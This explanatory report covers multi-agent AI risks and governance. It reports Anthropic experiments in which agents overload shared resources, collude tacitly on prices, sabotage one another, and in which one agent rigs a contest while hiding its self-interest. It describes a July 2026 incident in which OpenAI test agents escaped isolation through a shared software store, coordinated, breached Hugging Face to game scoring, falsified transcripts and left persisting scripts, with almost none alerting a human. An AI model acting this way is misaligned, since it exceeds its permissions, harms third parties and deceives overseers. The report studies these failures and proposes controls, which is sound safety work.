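A single agent benefits from asking more often, because it is then more likely to claim the next free place. When every agent does this, none gains an advantage and the requests clog the system. We can tell from Anthropic's figures how much traffic the agents wasted, but we can't tell how much work they lost because Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have handled.

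Programs collecting training data have caused similar trouble outside experiments by accidentally taking down small code-hosting websites, as *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that more capable agents can worsen overload when a resource is scarce. Agents can also use too little of a resource, as *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports.

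Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how willing the model is to collaborate. A limit in the queue's software, such as one request per agent per second, would not depend on either.

### Matching prices without messages

A forum that helps agents share a queue could also help sellers fix prices. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard market model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Every seller paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. Each could win customers by undercutting the others, so competition should push the price down towards cost.

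When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Reid and colleagues call this explicit collusion, and a person who reads the messages can detect it. When Anthropic then removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers. Reid and colleagues would call this tacit collusion if it kept prices high. They cite German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

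Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers competing hard would also charge the same price, just above cost. Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares prices with the level expected under competition. Its agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and could not send messages.

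| Sellers | Price above competitive level (%) |
|---|---|
| Two with the same settings | 22 |
| Three with the same settings | 36 |
| Four with the same settings | 11 |
| Five with the same settings | 3 |
| Two, one of which seeks only short-term profit | 10 |
| Two, one of which sees less market data | 7 |
| Two, one with a smaller model | 21 |

These results support Anthropic's claim for small groups of identical agents, but they also show how easily the effect can weaken. The number of sellers needed to prevent the effect probably depends on the market. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce instead of setting prices directly, and still kept prices above the competitive level.

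How a company sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they saw only a summary of their own profits and set a range of likely prices for many rounds at a time. A regulator who inspects only the model and the prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

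The Cooperative AI Foundation says that Claude agents formed cartels and lied in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8. Developers may therefore struggle to make agents hard to exploit without also making them more ruthless.

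### A fact that only one agent knows

Anthropic tested group judgement with hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists developed to study human groups. In an invented example, four agents choose between two houses. All of them know that the first is cheaper and larger, but only one knows that its foundations are cracked. The group can choose correctly only if that agent mentions the cracks and the others give them enough weight.

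The four agents hold a discussion and then vote. Across 400 runs per model, a majority chose correctly in about 85% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every run, so the groups failed at sharing and weighing information rather than at the decision itself.

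*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) separates these abilities in a similar way, using a different company's model. GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 73% of cases when it had all the facts, but in less than 1% when it had only its own share and no discussion had taken place. People also struggle with such tasks. *Consilience* (2026) cites an analysis of many studies in which human groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts known to one member.

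Making agents more suspicious would have mixed effects. In another of Anthropic's tests, a listener agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Suspicion helps against the lying scout, but in the house example it would make the group more likely to dismiss the one agent that knows about the cracks.

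Four matching votes may give a supervisor little evidence that a choice is right if all four agents relied on the same shared facts. Collecting each agent's facts before the discussion and giving the full list to one agent would be safer. In Anthropic's test, a single agent with the full list almost always chose correctly.

### Three agents, three languages

In its last experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), but only one version could replace the original. All three agents could change the machine the program ran on, and none knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

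With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent cut off the others' access |
| Passivity | All but one agent stopped taking part |
| Truce | All agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in another way |
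| Unresolved | The conflict continued until time ran out |

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. But the 98% includes runs in which one agent locked out the others and later restored their access. The figure measures how the conflicts ended and is weak evidence of how much damage the agents did before that.

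Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but gives no details. The company deliberately set up the conflict and gave the agents enough access to lock one another out. The results are good evidence that such conflicts can escalate, but they don't show how often they do in ordinary use.

### Truces and the users' instructions

In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict in writing and asked a person to step in. People still decided which language to use.

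In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which version ran fastest. The Rust agent proposed a test that looked neutral, but noted in its reasoning that Rust would probably win. The other two agents accepted the result, gave up the codebase and abandoned their users' instructions.

Two of the three users would have lost anyway, since only one version could replace the original. The problem is that no person chose which one. A company might prefer Go because its staff can maintain it, even if the Rust version runs faster, but the agents decided that speed mattered. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, makes a similar point and argues that agents should not be able to negotiate away a user's right to accept or reject the result.

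The contest was also hard to observe. The Go user could read the proposal in the shared messages and find it fair, because the evidence of self-interest was in the Rust agent's reasoning.

A settlement could also make later corrections harder. If the Go user told their agent to resume work, the agent would have to break its agreement with the others. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that agents which each accept correction can, under certain conditions, resist it as a group. Anthropic did not test whether its agents would have resisted such an instruction, so the outcomes of the contests may have been easy to overturn.

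Agents can also make agreements that people would welcome. In a study by Bau Lab (2026), one agent noticed repeated attempts at manipulation and warned another, and the two adopted a more cautious policy without anyone asking them to. A ban on all agreements between agents would have prevented this agreement too.

A narrower rule would cover only agreements that change or drop a user's task. The harness could hold such an agreement until that user confirms it. In the contests, the Go and TypeScript users would each have received one question before their agents gave up.

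## July 2026: agents meant to be isolated organise themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a security test and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company whose website supplied HuggingGPT with specialist models. In Anthropic's experiments, peer agents shared a codebase, a market or a queue because the researchers wanted them to interact. OpenAI's agents formed a multi-agent system that nobody had designed, because they had access to the same software.

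Most of the evidence comes from two reports of 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's technical report gives the operator's account, including earlier warning signs.

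### From a missing file to an attack

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to break in through that flaw. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent that needs a missing file leaves a note in a shared software store. Others find such notes and add their own |
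| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store. Responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Traffic from agents crashes the store. OpenAI replaces it, which deletes the messages, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests begin exchanging messages through the new store |
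| 9 July | One agent starts assigning work to many others |
| 10 July | An agent finds access keys to Hugging Face accounts exposed online and posts them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds join in |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at about 01:30 UTC |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
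| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems.

### A software store becomes a message board

Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Agents could see what others had fetched from the store, and the permissions they needed to install software also let them leave short pieces of text for others to read.

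Reid and colleagues define a link broadly enough that the store could connect the agents before any of them wrote a message. Each of the 1,200 agents needed only its own connection to the store. Together, these connections allowed 719,400 pairs of agents to communicate, although a diagram of the intended design would have shown no links between agents.

The agent that founded the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. By 13 July, the total exceeded 70,000 messages and files.

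Tasks that agents could not solve were a major cause. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93 / 198}{0.07 / 700} \approx 47$$

Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. The larger budgets gave them more time to look for other routes as well as to attempt the intended solution.

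Training probably also contributed. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents in training had improvised their own communication channels, and the training had rewarded this. OpenAI believes the habit carried over to the test. Its review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the model's training runs. The outside investigators did not examine the training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

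### An orchestrator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board's first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder. It had a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and suggested that it take over the research. The second agent reasoned that it should delegate the work instead of doing it all itself, and it sent hundreds of assignments.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Its share fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that began with the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

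The successor told some agents to find others with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks but would give the other agents useful information. Before one such experiment, an agent reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

The successor could not compel the other agents. In Anthropic's game experiment, even an appointed chief executive had made little difference. The agents here may have cooperated more readily because many were stuck on impossible tasks and shared the goal of finding a general way to mislead the scoring. Their training in collaboration may also have led them to read a message from another agent as an instruction.

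The group was organised much more loosely than the Research feature, where the lead agent assigns all the work. Agents other than the successor sent about nine-tenths of the assignments, so shutting the successor down would not have stopped the group. When the attack on Hugging Face grew, different agents took over most of the coordination.

Together, the agents achieved some things that one agent working for a long time probably could not have. But they never found a general way to cheat the scoring during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. The investigators could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

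### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

As more agents shared files and tools, they began to interfere with one another. They developed rules for handling this without instructions from a person or a prompt. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file or a piece of work, use HOLD or STOP to ask others to pause, and use VETO to object to a proposal.

In one case, a team had agreed that only one agent would update a shared file. The file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, then announced that it would restore the file after a countdown unless someone vetoed this. No one did, so it restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent and held back its own changes.

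The rules did not always work this well. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then treated their silence as consent. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys for this, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

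A veto could also restrain an agent. One agent had found a way to send e-mail and asked the board whether it should write to a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first complied. The investigators think the same agents probably took part in the attack. The board's rules may have prevented one harm, but people had no role in them and could not rely on them to prevent other harms.

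### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. An AI agent sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could assign several motives to each. These were the most common:

| Motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Access to the scoring system or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
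| Shared infrastructure or access keys | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |

When the same AI agent picked one main motive for each, about 60 were after the scoring system and 30 after solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate.

In other accounts, the agents' search for test answers is more prominent. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal them, and Hugging Face's investigators reached a similar view. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In all the accounts, the agents attacked the company to pass the test.

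Much of this effort was also unnecessary. The agents believed that the scoring checked how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI was not running such a check. Hundreds of agents repeated this mistake to one another.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued because its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it", while another refused to take part. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it. Others posted warnings on the message board, but as in the simulated consultancy, the agents shared their objections only with each other. A simple way to contact a person would have removed one obstacle, but it is uncertain how many agents would have used it.

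### What OpenAI assumed and when it noticed

OpenAI restricted each agent's own connections, assuming that a sandbox without direct internet access would isolate its agent. But every sandbox could connect to the same store, which could reach other systems. The agents used the store to communicate with one another and then to reach the internet. OpenAI has since concluded that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can reach shared services.

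People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem before the attack. A team noticed the messages in late May, and on 27 June responders understood that agents were using the store as a message board. But when the leaders responsible for incident response dealt with the crash in early July, they did not know about the board, or did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as missed warnings. The failure was at least partly one of escalation, because the staff who had the information were not the ones deciding whether to resume the tests.

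The July repair also fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI replaced the store, deleted its contents and closed the weakness that the agents had used to gain administrator access. The repair did not change the agents' tendency to look for a shared channel, and new agents found one the day after testing resumed.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Later activity inside OpenAI's systems triggered the alert on 19 July. While investigating the alert, OpenAI found access keys belonging to Hugging Face and asked the company to replace them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned of its role when it then heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled the keys.

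### How the activity ended

Activity fell most at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. All eleven main coordinators that the investigators identified had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which or why. There is no evidence that anyone ended them in response to the attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

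OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert, and had blocked new ones by the next day. Removing the model took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with models of the same family, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version.

Stopping the agents also left their work in place for later ones to use, and would have done so even if the stop command had reached every running agent. Some had set up scripts that kept sending messages after the agents themselves had finished. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier ones had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders had to disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts they had created.

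### Why reconstruction was hard

Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of which contained several million tokens. Suppose each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, and a person read 250 words per minute:

$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 750{,}000}{250 \times 60} = 65{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

That is more than 30 years of full-time reading, not counting the time needed to compare transcripts. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided.

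These analysis agents were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they could not rule out that it had.

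The records were incomplete as well. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators estimate that the final set covers slightly over 90% of the activity on the board. In a random sample of 100 messages from the board, an analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and linked another six to a probable sender. Some agents had also communicated outside the board, and sandbox restarts had erased parts of other transcripts.

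The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, falsifying passages in about 7% of the transcripts (at least 96). The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to mislead the automatic scoring, not people. But more skilful alterations would be harder to find, so the true share is probably higher.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false passages in the transcripts it gave to the investigators. OpenAI may mean that no agent rewrote a log afterwards, and the investigators found no case of that either. A complete log can still be inaccurate if the agent can influence what goes into it.

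The methods for finding the agent at fault look for one decisive step in a single log, so they would also have worked poorly here. The attack depended on the founder's request for help, OpenAI's impossible tasks and the shared store, and only the request appears as an agent's action.

### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the training incidents in May and the events of 19 July. The agreed questions also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

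METR took no payment, but the authors acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or verify its claims, so the account of the warning signs OpenAI missed comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

### A rare accident or a pattern

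OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. Its test agents also lacked the protections in its products. In preliminary experiments, using a product's instructions and harness reduced attempts to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so the incident is weak evidence of how often customers' agents would make such attempts. Within OpenAI's research, however, these conditions were not rare. About a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, and agents had been leaving notes for one another since May.

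California disputes that this was an isolated failure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim.

Security specialists tend to see familiar problems. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées*, from the French engineering publication Techniques de l'Ingénieur, argues that the agents were faster than a human expert but not cleverer, and that they exploited classic weaknesses such as exposed keys. This supports ordinary precautions, but they also have to allow for agents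 that share each discovery within minutes.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, still considers the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Exame notes that this is his personal estimate. The incident shows that agents can organise against their operator's wishes, but it can't be used to calculate the risk of an existential catastrophe.

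### Changes at OpenAI

OpenAI's main change in monitoring is to have software examine the reasoning and actions of many more agents, including those in training and tests. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software detecting something worrying. Staff are on call around the clock for the most serious alerts, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI was also developing a way to stop all runs of a particular test or type of agent at once, and to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

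OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote about their plans and rarely tried to hide them from people. But OpenAI based this claim on a review of an incident it already knew about. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the test had continued even though responders understood what the agents were doing.

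A later incident suggests that this gap remained. On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. If so, the response took about twice as long as the two 30-minute limits together would allow. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days, until 1 October.

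About three weeks later, OpenAI said it would train its leading models without internet access. It has built a large collection of stored web pages, an "offline world", for them to use instead. Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports that Anthropic doubts whether this can replace the real web for complex research tasks. Removing internet access would close one route out, but agents could still communicate through any service they share inside the offline world.

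EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. That week, OpenAI named four outside organisations that will work with its internal models and systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This gives METR a chance to examine safeguards that it could not assess in August.

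## Agents that belong to different organisations

OpenAI owned every agent in the July attack, so it had the authority to stop them all once it understood what was happening. When agents belong to different organisations, nobody has that authority over the whole system. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the rules that every agent in an interaction shares:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent.
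- **Federated governance:** several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or take from a platform's owner.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and any common standards are voluntary.

Suppose a car insurer uses agents to handle claims. At first they work only with one another, then with repairers' agents on a shared platform, and finally with unknown agents on the internet.

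| | Insurer's agents only | Shared platform | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The insurer instructs every agent | Each company instructs its own agents, and all accept the platform's rules | The insurer instructs only its own agents |
| Observe | The insurer can read every trace | Each company reads its own traces, and the platform can watch the messages between companies | The insurer sees its own traces and the messages it receives |
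| Trace | The insurer's logs can cover the whole chain | The companies have to join their logs | The trail usually ends where the insurer's systems end |
| Stop | The insurer can shut down every agent | Each company shuts down its own agents, and the platform can suspend any of them | The insurer can shut down its own agents and refuse contact with others |

An insurer can misjudge which tier it is in. If it builds a claims service for human customers and a customer's personal agent fills in the form, the system includes an agent the insurer doesn't govern.

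### The insurer's own agents

An intake agent reads the customer's documents, an assessment agent checks whether the policy covers the damage, and a payment agent pays the claim. The insurer controls all three, so the new failures come mostly from what they pass to one another.

Reid and colleagues suggest that agents send each other a fixed form instead of free text. For an insurance claim, the form could have fields for the policy number, the date of the incident, the amount and the supporting documents. If the intake agent leaves the date empty, software can detect the gap and send the form back, whereas an agent reading a paragraph that omits the date might assume one and continue.

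A form can still contain false information, and other agents may accept it as fact. This happened in mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment where agents running on several companies' models share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling shared files with their creator and the evidence behind them. They also suggest mixing models from different companies, but acknowledge that the agents in this case were already mixed.

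An agent that handles several customers' claims in one context may also reveal one customer's details to another. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models summarising meetings leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, even with explicit privacy instructions. That study dates from 2023 and 2024, so current models may do better. A safer design gives the agent placeholders for names and addresses, so it never handles the real data. Ordinary software inserts each item only after checking that the recipient may see it.

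### Repairers' agents on a shared platform

The insurer could send damage reports to repairers' agents, which would quote prices and book cars in. Few systems like this exist yet. For example, agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but the suppliers still use human negotiators.

The platform can reject messages that don't fit its format, but the companies may understand the same field differently. The insurer might use "authorised" to mean that the repairer may inspect the car, while the repairer takes it to mean that it may start work. The companies therefore have to agree on definitions as well as a format. The platform can also require both agents to restate the terms before a deal takes effect, so that people can review the two versions and software can compare them.

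The companies' interests differ too. A repairer's agent could report an unfinished job as finished, or overstate a job's urgency to get scarce parts first. Repairers' agents could also collude to keep prices high, as sellers did in the simulated markets. Reid and colleagues list controls such as rules of conduct, records of each agent's past behaviour and a procedure for disputes. They note that companies can profit from collusion, so the platform has to make the controls against it compulsory for everyone.

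The insurer can't reverse a deal on its own once the repairer has ordered parts. A cooling-off period would give a person time to cancel, but would delay the repair.

An investigator tracing a mistake across two companies needs agent identities that both companies recognise and a log that neither can alter unnoticed. Each company can cryptographically sign its own entries. A signature shows that the company vouches for an entry but does not prove that the entry is true.

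Some patterns are visible only across companies, such as a customer claiming for the same damage from several insurers. Companies can sometimes find these patterns without sharing customer data. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead.

### Unknown agents on the internet

Once the insurer accepts claims from any agent, it may not know who owns the agent or whether a person is involved. Reid and colleagues advise treating every outside agent as potentially hostile, even after several honest dealings, because an agent can build up trust and then cheat when more money is at stake.

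An organisation can take two opposite approaches when its agent deals with other organisations' agents. One is to restrict the agent to a narrow task. For example, an insurer's public agent could turn submitted documents into structured data but have no power to approve or pay claims. This works whether a person or an agent wrote the documents, but the agent can't negotiate. The other approach is to give the agent more freedom and have it deal with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. This depends on shared services for checking identities and reputations, and those services are still immature.

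The July attack shows how agents can be harder to trace when the evidence is split between two organisations. Hugging Face had evidence from its own servers, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but took days to connect them to the attack. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could shut them down.

Some failures arise when many agents react in the same way. If one insurer cuts its price slightly, thousands of customers' agents might switch to it at once. If it then raises its price, they might all leave for the next cheapest insurer. A marketplace could slow this cycle by requiring a delay before each switch, but nobody could impose such a delay on the whole internet. Reid and colleagues infer this possible failure from known market behaviour and do not report a case involving language-model agents.

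### What the two protocols reveal

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes two common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents with tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) connects them with one another.

An MCP tool description would specify how the insurer's agent should call a repairer's price calculator, but not what the calculator does with the photos afterwards or whether another agent is behind it.

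In A2A, an agent introduces itself with a file called an agent card. A repairer's card could look like this (an invented example, without the connection and security details):

```json
{
  "name": "Repair quotes",
  "description": "Quotes prices and dates for car body repairs",
  "provider": { "organization": "Northside Repairs" },
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "quote-repair",
      "name": "Quote a repair",
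      "description": "Takes photos and a damage report, returns a price"
    }
  ]
}
```

The insurer's agent can then send a task, follow its status and receive the result. The repairer's agent can ask for more information along the way. The protocol doesn't require that agent to reveal its model, instructions, reasoning or tools, or whether it has passed the work to someone else. This protects the repairer's business secrets, but the insurer can see only that a task is in progress, not how the agent is doing it.

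A2A also lets the insurer's agent ask the repairer's system to cancel a task. This is weaker than a stop command, because that system may be unable to cancel it, for example if the work is already finished.

The card is the repairer's own description of its agent, much like the model descriptions that HuggingGPT relied on. A digital signature can confirm who published the card, but not whether the agent's quotes are good. Tool descriptions have a similar problem, and AI may have written them. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute in which signs of AI authorship on MCP servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

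Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and Google introduced A2A in 2025. The Linux Foundation now hosts both as open projects. In its June 2026 update, IMDA still describes agent protocols as maturing and lists newer ones for shopping and payments from OpenAI, Google and Alipay. Reid and colleagues warn that suppliers may choose different standards or implement the same one differently, so agents from two companies may still be unable to work together.

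### How permissions pass along a chain

Suppose a claims manager allows the insurer's orchestrator to approve repairs of up to $10,000. The orchestrator creates a worker agent for one claim and lets it approve up to $4,000. The worker hires a repairer's agent, which orders parts from a supplier's agent.

Reid and colleagues suggest narrowing permissions at every step and checking them again before every sensitive action. If $P_k(t)$ is the set of actions that agent $k$ in the chain may take at time $t$, these two rules are:

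$$P_1(t) \supseteq P_2(t) \supseteq \dots \supseteq P_n(t), \qquad a \text{ is allowed at } t \text{ only if } a \in P_1(t) \cap \dots \cap P_n(t)$$

Under the first rule, no agent can pass on a permission it doesn't have. Under the second, every permission in the chain must still be valid when the agent acts. In one example, a buyer mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start of the several-day negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer then has to go through the marketplace's dispute process, because the deal is with another company.

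Even if both rules hold, the agents can overspend as a group. If an orchestrator has a limit of $10,000 and its five workers have a limit of $4,000 each, the workers can together spend $20,000. Software therefore also has to track their total spending.

Responsibility can be lost at several points in the chain. For example, the intake agent has no permission to make payments, but it could ask the payment agent to make one, and the payment agent might treat the request as proof of approval. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the payment agent has to check the approval itself rather than trust the intake agent.

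If several agents use one account, the log may show a payment without showing which agent made it or on whose behalf. An agent can also keep running after the agent that created it has stopped. An orchestrator should shut down its workers when it shuts down, and each worker should have a time limit in case the shutdown signal doesn't arrive.

Sometimes no single agent is at fault because many reasonable steps combined to cause the harm. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations decide in advance who will answer for the outcome. The insurer can name someone for its own agents, but it needs a contract to settle how much of the loss the repairer bears.

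### Proving whose agent it is

Each running agent needs its own identity, linked to a named owner, so that people can trace its actions to someone responsible. Within a company, existing systems for managing employees' access can provide these identities. A shared platform can issue them to its members' agents.

Technical standards for agent identities on the open internet exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues them. For websites, a free service called Let's Encrypt automatically issues the certificates needed for secure connections. Reid and colleagues see no equivalent for agents and no single party with the standing or funding to build one. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might rely on it. Identities that expire quickly reduce this problem but are awkward for agents that run for months.

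Without verified owners, a large number of agents is poor evidence of independent support. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents:

$$\frac{1{,}500{,}000}{17{,}000} \approx 88$$

The insurer might trust a repairer because 88 agents had recommended it, but the repairer could own all 88. To prevent this, a reputation service would have to count owners instead of agents.

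Payment companies have made more progress. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. This helps identify who is responsible for a payment, though it doesn't show whether the agent followed the cardholder's instructions.

### How much evidence supports the controls

Reid and colleagues present their controls as options that "could in principle" address a failure. They did not test the controls, and they leave the choice to each organisation. The table shows the support they cite for some of the main controls.

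| Control | Support cited |
|---|---|
| Fixed forms between agents | Two studies of failures and a developer's blog post |
| Prompts that make agents reconsider or add a dissenting agent | One study of conformity in language models |
| Placeholders for private data | A blog post, a research paper and an existing software tool |
| Narrower permissions at each step | One paper on agent identity |
| New permission check before each sensitive action | An industry list of security risks |
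| Shutdown that passes to worker agents | One 2023 paper on good practice |
| Time limits on worker agents | None |
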